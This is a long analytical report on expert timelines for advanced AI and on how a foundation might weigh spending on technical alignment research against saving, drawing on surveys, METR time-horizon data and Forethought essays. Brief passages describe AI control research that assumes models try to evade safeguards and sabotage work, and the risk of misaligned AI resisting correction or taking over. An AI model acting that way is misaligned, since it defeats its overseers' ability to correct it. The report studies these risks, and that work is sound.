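# Expert forecasts of advanced AI and the case for more spending on technical alignment research

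## The decision and the terms in which it is argued

Technical alignment research is scientific and engineering work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. The work exists because developers train a system by rewarding it for scoring well on some measure, and a system can score well without having learned what they wanted. AI companies, universities, government institutes and charities all employ people to do this work.

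A foundation with a fixed sum for reducing the dangers of AI has to decide how much to spend on technical alignment research, how much to spend on other work on AI, and how much to keep in its endowment for later. The split depends partly on when very capable AI will arrive. If it is four years away, a doctoral programme that opens next autumn will produce its first graduates too late, and money kept in the endowment may never be useful. If it is forty years away, hurried projects on today's models may be obsolete long before anyone needs them. Experts asked for dates in large surveys have given answers that are decades apart.

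### What counts as technical alignment research

The consultancy Arb Research reviews the field every year. Its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers technical work meant to stop future AI systems from having large harmful effects that nobody intended. In work on control, researchers at Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies assume that a model is already trying to get round its safeguards, and design procedures for getting useful work from it while catching sabotage. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings; a team at Anthropic, for instance, traces the internal steps by which a language model reaches an answer. In inoculation prompting, developers ask for mild misbehaviour during training so that a small bad habit does not become a general one.

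The field has no clear boundary, which matters for budgets. Arb Research includes the routine adjustment of models after their main training, which most of the industry pays for because customers want models that follow instructions. Counting that work makes the field much larger than counting only research on systems that might deceive their overseers. "AI safety research" is a broader category still. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a survey of machine-learning researchers, defined it as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, and gave work on bias in models and research on public policy as examples. Researchers who said society should give such work more priority were not necessarily endorsing a larger alignment budget.

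The other options for funding fall mostly outside Arb Research's map. One is regulation and governance, which means writing laws and standards, staffing the bodies that enforce them, and working on policy inside governments and AI companies. Some donors would rather pay for efforts to slow or pause the development of more capable systems. Others favour social resilience, which means preparing for harm that happens anyway, such as by strengthening defences against cyberattacks or engineered diseases.

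### A date for what?

In this debate, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which a stated AI milestone arrives. People often don't state the milestone, and two people who expect the same events can give dates ten years apart if they mean different milestones. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi distinguishes several dates that the word can refer to: when a system with particular abilities arrives, when some effect in the physical world occurs, when AI has taken over AI research, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

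Three milestones recur in this report. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition; here it means AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all non-physical work. In its survey, AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It defines full automation of labour (FAOL) as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. For the HLMI question, AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage (its example is sitting on a jury), and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

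HLMI and FAOL both require physical work and AGI does not, so a machine that could do everything a lawyer or programmer does but could not fix a boiler would count only as AGI. HLMI and FAOL are also closer in meaning than their names suggest. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if the definitions are read literally, FAOL should be feasible no later than HLMI.

The date that matters to a foundation is the last one at which research it funds can still change the outcome, and that may fall well before HLMI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a narrower milestone that it calls the superhuman AI researcher, a system able to take over AI research. thezvi expects broader abilities to follow quickly once such a system can build its successors. On that view, a foundation planning around HLMI would be using the wrong date. The choice of date matters less to someone who expects progress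 to stay slow even after AI research is automated.

### Why the median misleads

The usual headline figure is the median date, the year by which a forecaster or pooled group gives the milestone a 50% chance of being reached. AI Impacts asked half its respondents how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and asked the other half how likely it was to exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. It then fitted a smooth cumulative curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year at which the average crossed 50%.

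Reducing a forecast to its median discards a lot of information, including the chance that AGI arrives early. Suppose two hypothetical forecasters, Ruth and Omar, both have a median of 2040 for AGI. Ruth thinks progress is fast and erratic, and gives a 25% chance of arrival by the end of 2030. Omar thinks several slow steps remain, and gives 2%. A project that helps only if AGI arrives by then is worth about twelve times as much on Ruth's view as on Omar's. If a survey pooled their forecasts, the median would still be 2040, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 would be 13.5%, which is far from either forecaster's estimate.

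In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a wide probability distribution over when advanced AI will arrive. One reason is that so many informed people disagree that anyone who gives a narrow range of years must assume their equals rarely have better judgment than they do. Another is that many of those experts hold wide distributions themselves, including people famous for expecting AI soon. The first reason is strongest where the experts have separate evidence, and weaker where they have all read the same few graphs. Even so, a foundation usually knows less than the forecasters do, so it is hard to see why it should be more confident than they are as a group. Arguing from the short end of the range, thezvi concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens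 in 2027.

### Time horizon

Forecasters who want something firmer than opinion often start from a measurement by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which amounts to

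chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a human, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half.

A model's horizon measures task difficulty, though people regularly misread it as the length of time the model can work alone. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A horizon of about two hours also doesn't mean a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

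One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), warns against treating its estimates as precise. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Horizons on tasks that involve viewing and operating a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for the models hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

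Forecasters use the measure to estimate timelines by extrapolating its growth. The Opus 4.5 estimate is about five doublings short of a working month of 167 hours. METR reports a long-run trend of one doubling every six or seven months, and at seven months each, five doublings would take about three years. Over the nine months before January 2026, however, horizons grew about sixfold, and at that pace five doublings would take about a year and a half. Extending the forecast from there to AGI requires further assumptions about whether growth speeds up. According to METR, changing one such assumption in the AI Futures Project's model can move the predicted date of the first fully automated programmer anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

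METR has also struggled to keep its tasks hard enough for the models. In May 2026 it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A trend in tasks that a computer can mark may therefore be a poor guide to work that depends on judgement, such as deciding which alignment experiment to run.

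### Calibration and the Brier score

How much a foundation should trust a forecaster depends on the forecaster's record. The basic test of a record is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives fifty separate events a 20% chance each, about ten should happen. If twenty-five do, the probabilities were too low.

Calibration alone is a weak test. In a town where it rains one day in five, a forecaster can say "20%" every morning, be perfectly calibrated, and never help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. For a single yes-or-no forecast it is

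(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% always scores 0.25. Ruth gave AGI a 25% chance by the end of 2030. If it has not arrived by then, she scores 0.25² = 0.0625. If it has, she scores 0.75² = 0.5625. Omar, at 2%, would score 0.0004 or 0.9604.

Because the score squares the error, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If Ruth believes 25%, her expected score is 0.1875, and copying Omar's 2% would worsen it to about 0.24. But one result is weak evidence of which of them is the better forecaster. Omar will score better if 2030 passes without AGI, and Ruth herself gives that a 75% chance. AGI arrives at most once, so a useful record has to come from many shorter-term questions whose answers are already known.

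### Comparing causes and weighing dates

Foundations that choose causes by expected effect usually ask how large a problem is, how far extra work would help, and how little others are already doing. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines the three so that they multiply to the quantity a donor wants:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per % of the problem solved) × (% solved per % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra dollar)

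The charity calls these scale, solvability and neglectedness. If a field spends $50 million a year and doubling its resources would solve 2% of its problem, an extra $1 million is a 2% increase and would solve roughly 0.04% of the problem. In an equally solvable field that already spent $500 million, the same grant would solve a tenth as much. An uncertain project counts at its expected value, so a 10% chance of solving the whole problem is worth the same as a certain 10% reduction.

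Solvability is usually the hardest of the three to estimate, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, and for research the estimate depends largely on expert judgement. The funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, uses nearly the same criteria. *Strategic Cause Selection* reports that over a decade the funder came to put significantly more weight on size and somewhat less on tractability, because problems that looked hopeless in one year sometimes became more tractable a few years later. That shift favours alignment research, because the case for it rests on the size of the possible harm and its tractability is disputed.

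The scores also depend on how broadly the problem is defined, and a narrow problem tends to score better than the broad one that contains it. Resources are harder to count when people do relevant work for other reasons, as when companies train models to be obedient because obedient models sell. 80,000 Hours counts only deliberate effort and lowers the solvability score to compensate. It has no general method for scoring a problem that will attract far more effort in future than it does now. This is a serious gap here, because other funders would have decades to step in if advanced AI arrives late.

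Putting dates into the calculation directly helps with this. The value of a grant is a sum over the possible dates of arrival, in which each term is the probability of that date multiplied by the good the grant does if that date is right:

V = Σ p(t) × g(t)

Below, Ruth and Omar apply the sum to two hypothetical grants of equal cost. One pays for monitoring tools for current models. The other pays to train doctoral students, who contribute nothing before 2031 and matter less after 2040, because by then others would have trained people anyway.

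| | By end of 2030 | 2031–2040 | After 2040 | Total for Ruth | Total for Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's probability | 25% | 25% | 50% | | |
| Omar's probability | 2% | 48% | 50% | | |
| Good done by monitoring tools | 10 | 4 | 1 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Good done by doctoral training | 0 | 6 | 4 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

Ruth and Omar have the same median forecast and agree on what each grant would achieve, but Ruth funds the tools and Omar funds the students. The same calculation should include money the foundation holds back, which would achieve almost nothing if advanced AI arrived before the foundation spent it. Models of spending over time calculate how fast to spend that money.

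Much of the dispute is about g(t), not the probabilities. g(t) is usually called leverage, which means how much good a unit of effort does if a given timeline turns out to be true. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* divides leverage into two parts. The first is the value of lowering the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes. This value is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The second is the value of improving the future that follows if no takeover happens. An early date for advanced AI raises leverage because fewer other people will have had time to help, but lowers it because the work has less time to mature.

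The benefit of a grant also depends on how close the chance of takeover is to 50%. Suppose a grant cuts the odds of takeover by 1%. A 50% chance falls by about a quarter of a percentage point, while a 95% or 5% chance falls by only about a twentieth of a point. Someone who thinks that AI arriving before 2031 would almost certainly end in takeover therefore has a reason to spend less on preparing for early dates, however likely they are. If Ruth makes a modest adjustment for this, lowering the good that the monitoring tools do by 2030 from 10 to 7, her total for them drops to 3.25, and she funds the students after all.

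## The case for spending much more on alignment research now

People who want a much larger alignment budget do not have to claim that they know when advanced AI will arrive. Their argument combines a modest chance of early arrival with a very large loss if things go badly. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI may arrive within a few years.
2. If it arrives misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, the harm could be very large and permanent.
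3. Research takes years to yield usable methods, and training researchers takes years more, so both have to begin well before anyone needs the results.
4. Companies that profit from AI will spend too little on safety, because most of the benefit of safety goes to other people.
5. The next dollar therefore does more good in alignment research than in other causes, and more good now than later.

The conclusion also assumes that money speeds up the research and that nobody else would have supplied the money.

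### The evidence for the premises

The claim about timing is modest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that even the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023, whose median date for HLMI was 2047, gave it a 10% chance by 2027. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects bolder forecasts. In August 2025, AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions) gave an 8 to 20% chance that growth in effective compute, or computing power adjusted for better algorithms, would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor unaided.

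There is also some evidence that progress has already sped up. METR reported in November 2026 that AI development at Anthropic had very roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of help from AI models. But Anthropic redacted the most important data, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found them divided on whether AI that improves AI would set off runaway growth in capabilities. Still, rejecting the timing premise means defending a probability close to zero, which is hard when researchers disagree this much.

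The harm could be permanent because a system capable enough to take control could also resist correction. After most disasters, survivors can rebuild and do better next time. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which many AI experts signed, ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He was giving his personal view, and he thinks the risk from today's models is low. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. These people are informed, but people who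 already feared AI are also the most likely to have chosen this work.

Hubinger also said that researchers have no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and are not clearly on track to find one. That supports the premise that research takes years, but research that slow may finish too late if advanced AI arrives early. Suppose a research programme takes five years. If it starts in January 2027, it finishes at the end of 2031, and if it starts three years later, it finishes at the end of 2034. The delay matters only if advanced AI arrives between those two dates, since neither version would be finished before the first date and both would be finished after the second. The case for starting slow work now therefore rests on the chance of arrival in the early 2030s. A high chance of arrival by 2030 is a reason to fund work that could finish in a year or two, such as better monitoring of current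 models, but not to hurry a five-year programme unless its partial results are useful.

The premise about companies is standard economics. A company funds safety research only while the benefit to the company itself covers the cost. Suppose a $200 million project would cut the chance of a $50 trillion disaster by a hundredth of a percentage point. The project is worth $5 billion to the world, but a company that would lose $1 trillion of its own value in the disaster gains only $100 million from it. That is less than the project costs, so the company declines to fund it.

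Competition makes the shortfall worse. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused it and OpenAI of racing to build systems they cannot fully control, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 272 experts over three rounds, and they ranked competitive dynamics among the five most likely sources of severe harm over the next five years. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks companies overstate how much competition constrains them and could stop unilaterally, as Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports. Either way, the claim that companies underfund alignment research is weakest for work that helps sell products, such as training models to follow instructions.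 The shortfall should be largest in research that helps only with future systems, or whose results any rival can copy.

### Why a 10 to 20% chance can be enough

Consider a funder choosing between spending a sum now and holding it for later. Suppose money spent now does 10 units of good if advanced AI arrives by the end of 2030, and 4 units if it arrives after that. Money held back does nothing in the early case. In the later case it does c units, where c is more than 4 because the funder has earned interest and learned which projects work. If p is the chance of early arrival, spending now is better when

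10p + 4(1 − p) > c(1 − p)

If waiting makes the money a quarter more effective, c is 5, and spending now scores higher whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. If a funder puts p at 15%, spending now scores 4.9 and waiting scores 4.25, so the funder has reason to spend now even though they think early arrival is unlikely.

The threshold depends heavily on the other numbers. If the chance of early arrival is 10%, waiting is better once it makes the money about 28% more effective, and at 20% the required gain rises to about 63%. The example also assumes that money does the most good in the early case. A funder who thinks early arrival would leave too little time for research to matter might replace the 10 with a 2. With c at 5, spending now would then be better only if the chance of early arrival was above a third.

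### The two assumptions about money

Alignment research can be compared with other causes by its cost per life saved. If there is a 15% chance that advanced AI arrives by the end of 2030, and a 10% chance that AI arriving then kills everyone, a $100 million research programme that removes a thousandth of that danger would save 120,000 of the eight billion people alive in expectation. That is about $830 per life, not counting future generations. If the chance of early arrival is half as large, the cost doubles to about $1,670 per life, which is still cheap. If the programme instead removes only a hundred-thousandth of the danger, the cost is about $83,000 per life. No measurement rules out either figure for the programme's effect, so the estimate depends much more on the assumption that money speeds the research than on the forecast.

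The cost per life depends nearly as much on the chance of disaster. In a 2022 exercise that Grace and colleagues cite, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. If 0.38% replaces the 10%, the programme costs about $22,000 a life.

Researchers' estimates of how funding affects progress are about AI capabilities. For the same 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024, preprint) asked respondents to imagine that AI had received only half as much funding over the previous decade. On the whole, respondents thought progress would have been substantially slower, but their estimates varied widely. So many answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood the question. The answers may not apply to alignment, because a company can buy more chips and watch its test scores rise, whereas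 alignment researchers have few scores they trust as much.

The assumption that nobody else would pay is about the specific project being funded. If a government institute would have funded the same work a year later, the grant makes the work happen one year earlier. If timelines are short, that year may be worth a lot, but it is worth less than the whole project, and a funder who ignores the difference will overestimate what the grant achieves.

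### What AI researchers say about priority and risk

AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading AI venues in four surveys how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", with five answers from "much less" to "much more". The share choosing "more" or "much more" was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The share had reached 72%, according to the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

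The surveys also ask how likely future AI progress is to wipe out humanity or leave it disempowered in a "similarly permanent and severe" way.

| | 2023 round | 2024 round |
|---|---|---|
| Want society to prioritise AI safety research more | 70% | 72% |
| Median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Gave a probability of 10% or more | 47% | 51% (three wordings pooled) |

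The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the answers as a whole changed much less. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and in 2023 nearly half the respondents already gave 10% or more, so a shift by a few respondents in every hundred was enough to move the median that far. The mean rose by only about two points.

Small differences in these answers may not mean much. In 2023 AI Impacts asked other respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. Of those respondents, 51% put the chance at 10% or more, compared with 47% for the broader question. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, so it cannot be more likely than all of them combined. Wording or chance must explain the gap, and either could also explain the rise between rounds. The broader question has no time limit and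 also covers deliberate misuse, so a respondent worried mainly about terrorists with engineered viruses could give a high answer.

### Whether respondents favour their own field

People who have made careers in AI may overrate its importance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. These researchers might exaggerate AI's power and therefore its danger. But self-interest probably gives most respondents to the AI Impacts survey a reason to oppose more funding for safety research. AI Impacts surveys AI researchers in general, and its question defines safety research as work not mainly aimed at improving capabilities. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human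 AI. When asked about people's concerns about future AI risks, 55% said these come from misunderstanding AI research to a large extent or almost entirely.

A more serious worry is that the researchers who replied may not be representative, since the response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. If researchers who want more safety work had been three times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share in 2024 would be about 46%, compared with the reported 72%. The same correction would lower the share giving a risk of 10% or more from 51% to about 26%.

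AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and revealing little about the survey's content in advance, and in 2023 it found that most groups responded at similar rates. Those checks can't rule out the problem, because researchers with the same job in the same country may differ in how much they worry. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an idea of how large the effect of self-selection can be. It reports that people who came to an event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question, about three times the researchers' mean, although differences in wording and date account for some of the gap.

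The 2024 sample is also biased in the other direction, because it probably has too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. Several insiders who have spoken publicly give high estimates of the risk. Smartmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and Irving put it at about half, in interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which says its sample is unrepresentative.

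Only a very large bias in these answers would undermine the argument that advocates base on them. Even after the threefold correction, about a quarter of researchers give at least a one-in-ten chance of an irreversible disaster. The case for more spending requires a risk worth planning for, even if most researchers put the chance lower.

### How much more, and on which research

The survey supports an increase but doesn't show how large it should be, so funders need other evidence to set the amount. Someone who would add a tenth to the budget and someone who would double it could both correctly answer "more". Respondents also compare against what they believe current effort to be, so the similar results in 2022, 2023 and 2024 do not show whether spending in those years closed any of the gap.

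The answers also help little in choosing between kinds of research, because the definition of safety research covers work on bias and public policy. In 2024, 83% of respondents thought that AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% and 43% for two scenarios in which a powerful AI has the wrong goals. Some of the 72% may therefore have had deepfakes in mind. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) used a definition closer to alignment, which included making systems better at following their operators' intentions. In that survey, 68% of respondents wanted safety prioritised more, so the broad definition is less likely to be the only reason for the majority. This result still doesn't show which projects to fund, and specialists are unsure too. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) found that uncertainty about which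 technical directions to pursue is one reason progress is held back.

AI Impacts also asked about a problem that is recognisably alignment, summarising the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% of respondents called this problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other AI problems.

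That counts against the claim that money does more good now than later. The comparison was with other problems in AI, not with spending the money later, but people who thought the work urgent would surely have rated it higher. They may have changed their minds since. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample is small, though, and Cybernews asked about danger, not about whether research done this year would reduce it.

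## The case for keeping part of the money for later

A funder who thinks advanced AI may well arrive early can still have good reason to save some of its money. Suppose a foundation has $100 million but can find only $40 million worth of strong alignment projects this year. The other $60 million would go to weaker projects that do a quarter as much good per dollar. Suppose also that a saved dollar will do as much good later as a dollar in a strong project does today, unless advanced AI arrives first, in which case it will do none. If the foundation thinks there is a 30% chance of that, a saved dollar does on average 70% as much good as a dollar in a strong project, compared with 25% for a dollar in a weaker one. The foundation should therefore spend $40 million and keep the rest. Funding the weaker projects now would be better only if it thought early arrival was more than 75% likely.

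People who favour saving think strong projects are scarce at any one time, because good ones take years to build. They also expect money to buy more later, because capital, staff and understanding all grow, and funders may one day be able to hire many capable AI workers.

### What grows while a funder waits

*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* gives growth figures for effective altruism, a movement whose donors pay for much of the field. It reports that the movement's membership grew by 10 to 20% a year between 2015 and 2020, and that the money its donors had committed, excluding the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, grew by 24% a year between 2015 and 2021. The sums it gives imply a rate closer to 20%. At 10 to 25% a year, resources would grow twofold to sixfold in eight years.

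Money can grow if a funder leaves it alone, but staff and understanding grow only if somebody pays for training and research. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that new researchers need time to get oriented, and that organisations need years to earn the trust of policymakers and AI companies. Grantmakers are scarce too. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes recruits with little experience who directed large sums within 18 months, but a team can take on only so many of them before it needs more managers. These are good reasons not to spend a fortune in one year, but also to start paying for training and new organisations now.

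The chance that transformative AI arrives soon reduces the value of slow projects less than people tend to assume. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A book that needs five years to have influence therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time once they account for AI timelines.

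One reader replied to Ord that work which assumes AI will come early usually remains useful if it comes late, while work which assumes AI will come late is less useful if it comes early. That seems right for much alignment research. A team that builds monitoring tools for today's models will still have its staff and experience in 2035.

### Three dates for automated AI research

Mia Taylor and William MacAskill set out the argument in more detail in a January 2026 note for Forethought. They imagine three dates by which AI might do all the work of AI research, and ask how much good a person's effort would do in each case. They leave aside how likely each case is.

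In the 2027 case, one of today's leading American companies probably builds advanced AI first. Improvements in software then drive very fast progress, often called an intelligence explosion, while most governments and industries have barely adopted AI. Donors with investments in AI companies are rich but can't spend most of their money well in time. In the 2035 case, the leader is probably still American, though it could be Chinese or a government project, and institutions have had a decade to get used to AI. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Safety researchers understand the problem much better by then, but many other funders may have entered the field.

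Taylor and MacAskill expect progress after automation to be slower if automation comes later. If each improvement in AI is hard to make, automation comes later and its effects build up more gradually. That would give governments more warning and give people more time to use weaker models they trust to supervise stronger ones.

### How much a future without takeover is worth

In Forethought's analysis, the best date to plan for depends on whether a project lowers the risk of AI takeover or improves the future that follows if no takeover happens. Improving that future matters only if humanity avoids takeover, which Taylor and MacAskill think is more likely at later dates, so they tentatively advise people doing this work to plan for around 2045. One reason to favor an earlier date is that today's models learn from human writing, which may make them easier to align than whatever replaces them.

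Technical alignment research mainly lowers the risk of AI takeover, and lowering that risk is worth more if the future without a takeover would be better. To compare futures, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated four probabilities per date and multiplied them. On their scale, a future under AI takeover scores 0 and the best achievable future scores 1. Each row below assumes no AI takeover and good outcomes in the rows above it. Each cell gives Taylor's figure first.

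| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of under 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a major war or engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Their values develop well and they can bargain with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
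| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill claim that the future is worth 30 to 50% more on medium timelines than on short ones, based on dividing their 2035 values by their 2027 values, which gives 1.29 for Taylor and 1.54 for MacAskill. They also claim that it is worth 55 to 90% more on medium timelines than on long ones, based on dividing the 2035 values by the 2045 values. However, Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not the 0.14 she lists. Correcting this narrows the range to roughly 60 to 75%, and the medium date still has the highest value.

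The middle date, 2035, does well because the total risk of concentrated power is lowest then by Taylor's estimates. She puts the chance that China gains a decisive lead at 10% for 2027, 30% for 2035 and 50% for 2045, and thinks about half of those cases would leave a tiny group in control. The risk from a Chinese lead therefore rises from about 5 percentage points to about 25. Over the same dates, the chance of a decisive American lead falls from 85% to 55% to 35%, and the chance that such a lead ends in a coup falls from 22% to 10% to 7%. The risk of an American coup therefore falls from about 19 percentage points to about 2.5.

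Yet the row on values contributes most to the difference between 2027 and 2035, and there Taylor and MacAskill are judging what sort of people will hold power decades from now. Taylor describes several of her numbers as "illegible guesses", and her value for the future in 2027 is nearly five times MacAskill's. They agree more closely on the ratios between dates, but they are colleagues who shared arguments, so the agreement is weak evidence. They call the note rough, and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put short timelines first. A funder can safely take the note's advice to ask how good the protected future would be, but the 30 to 50% figure is too fragile to justify moving much money.

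### Why researchers and funders get different advice

Forethought uses the upper estimate to set a threshold. If a future without takeover is worth 1 unit in the 2027 case and 1.5 units in the 2035 case, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case is worth as much as cutting it by 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Someone who could cut the risk by one point in the 2035 case therefore has more leverage in the 2027 case if they could cut it by more than 1.5 points there. At Taylor's lower estimate, the threshold is about 1.3 points.

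The threshold compares only leverage, so a funder still has to weight each case by its probability. If the 2035 case is twice as likely as the 2027 case, a project aimed at 2027 has to cut the risk by three percentage points to match a one-point cut from a project aimed at 2035.

Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well pass the threshold, and should plan for short timelines. An interpretability researcher who joins an existing team in January 2027 can do nearly a year's work by the end of that year, but a foundation that gives $500 million to new institutes in the same month will by then have paid mostly for recruitment and office leases. If timelines are short, Taylor and MacAskill expect the field to run short of skilled people before it runs short of money. They therefore advise funders to plan for dates closer to 2035, when there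 will have been time to build organisations that can use large sums.

The advice fits a large foundation better than a small one. A $300,000 grant that lets an existing team hire someone next month is much closer to direct work than to founding a new institute. A funder planning for 2035 may still need to spend some of the money well before then, because the organisations that will need it in 2033 may have to open in 2028.

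*Timelines to what?* makes a stronger case for early dates. It starts from AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which place 15% of those decisions' importance before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036, and 40% later. Relative to work done from 2029 to 2036, it then counts earlier work as three times as effective and later work as a third as effective. With these weights, 44% of the total falls before 2029. Without the extra weight on work before 2029, the share would be about 20%.

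The threefold figure is loosely based on a 2024 survey inside Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question, and it may be completely wrong, according to the essay. Its main example is a person deciding whether to take a master's degree, so the essay supports Forethought's advice to researchers more than it contradicts the advice to funders. 80,000 Hours (2026) similarly urges individuals to spend 2027 working on AI safety.

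### Hiring AI workers later

MacAskill has since argued for saving much more. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and his colleague Tom Davidson argue for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion. They think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times by then. AI workers that can fully replace people would also remove the hiring problem that makes organisations hard to expand, since a funder could run as many copies as it could afford. This does not establish that such workers could do good alignment research. MacAskill returned to the case for saving in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), written with Taylor.

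The funding platform Manifund replied that this would hold back far too much. According to its *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a draft of MacAskill's argument suggested that a large donor might give about 5% of its philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund would give 30 to 50%. Other likely donors already hold shares in AI companies, so their money would grow along with the saver's. In Manifund's example, a billion dollars is half of this year's philanthropic funding. If it grows tenfold while $100 billion a year from other donors also grows tenfold, it becomes 1% of the total.

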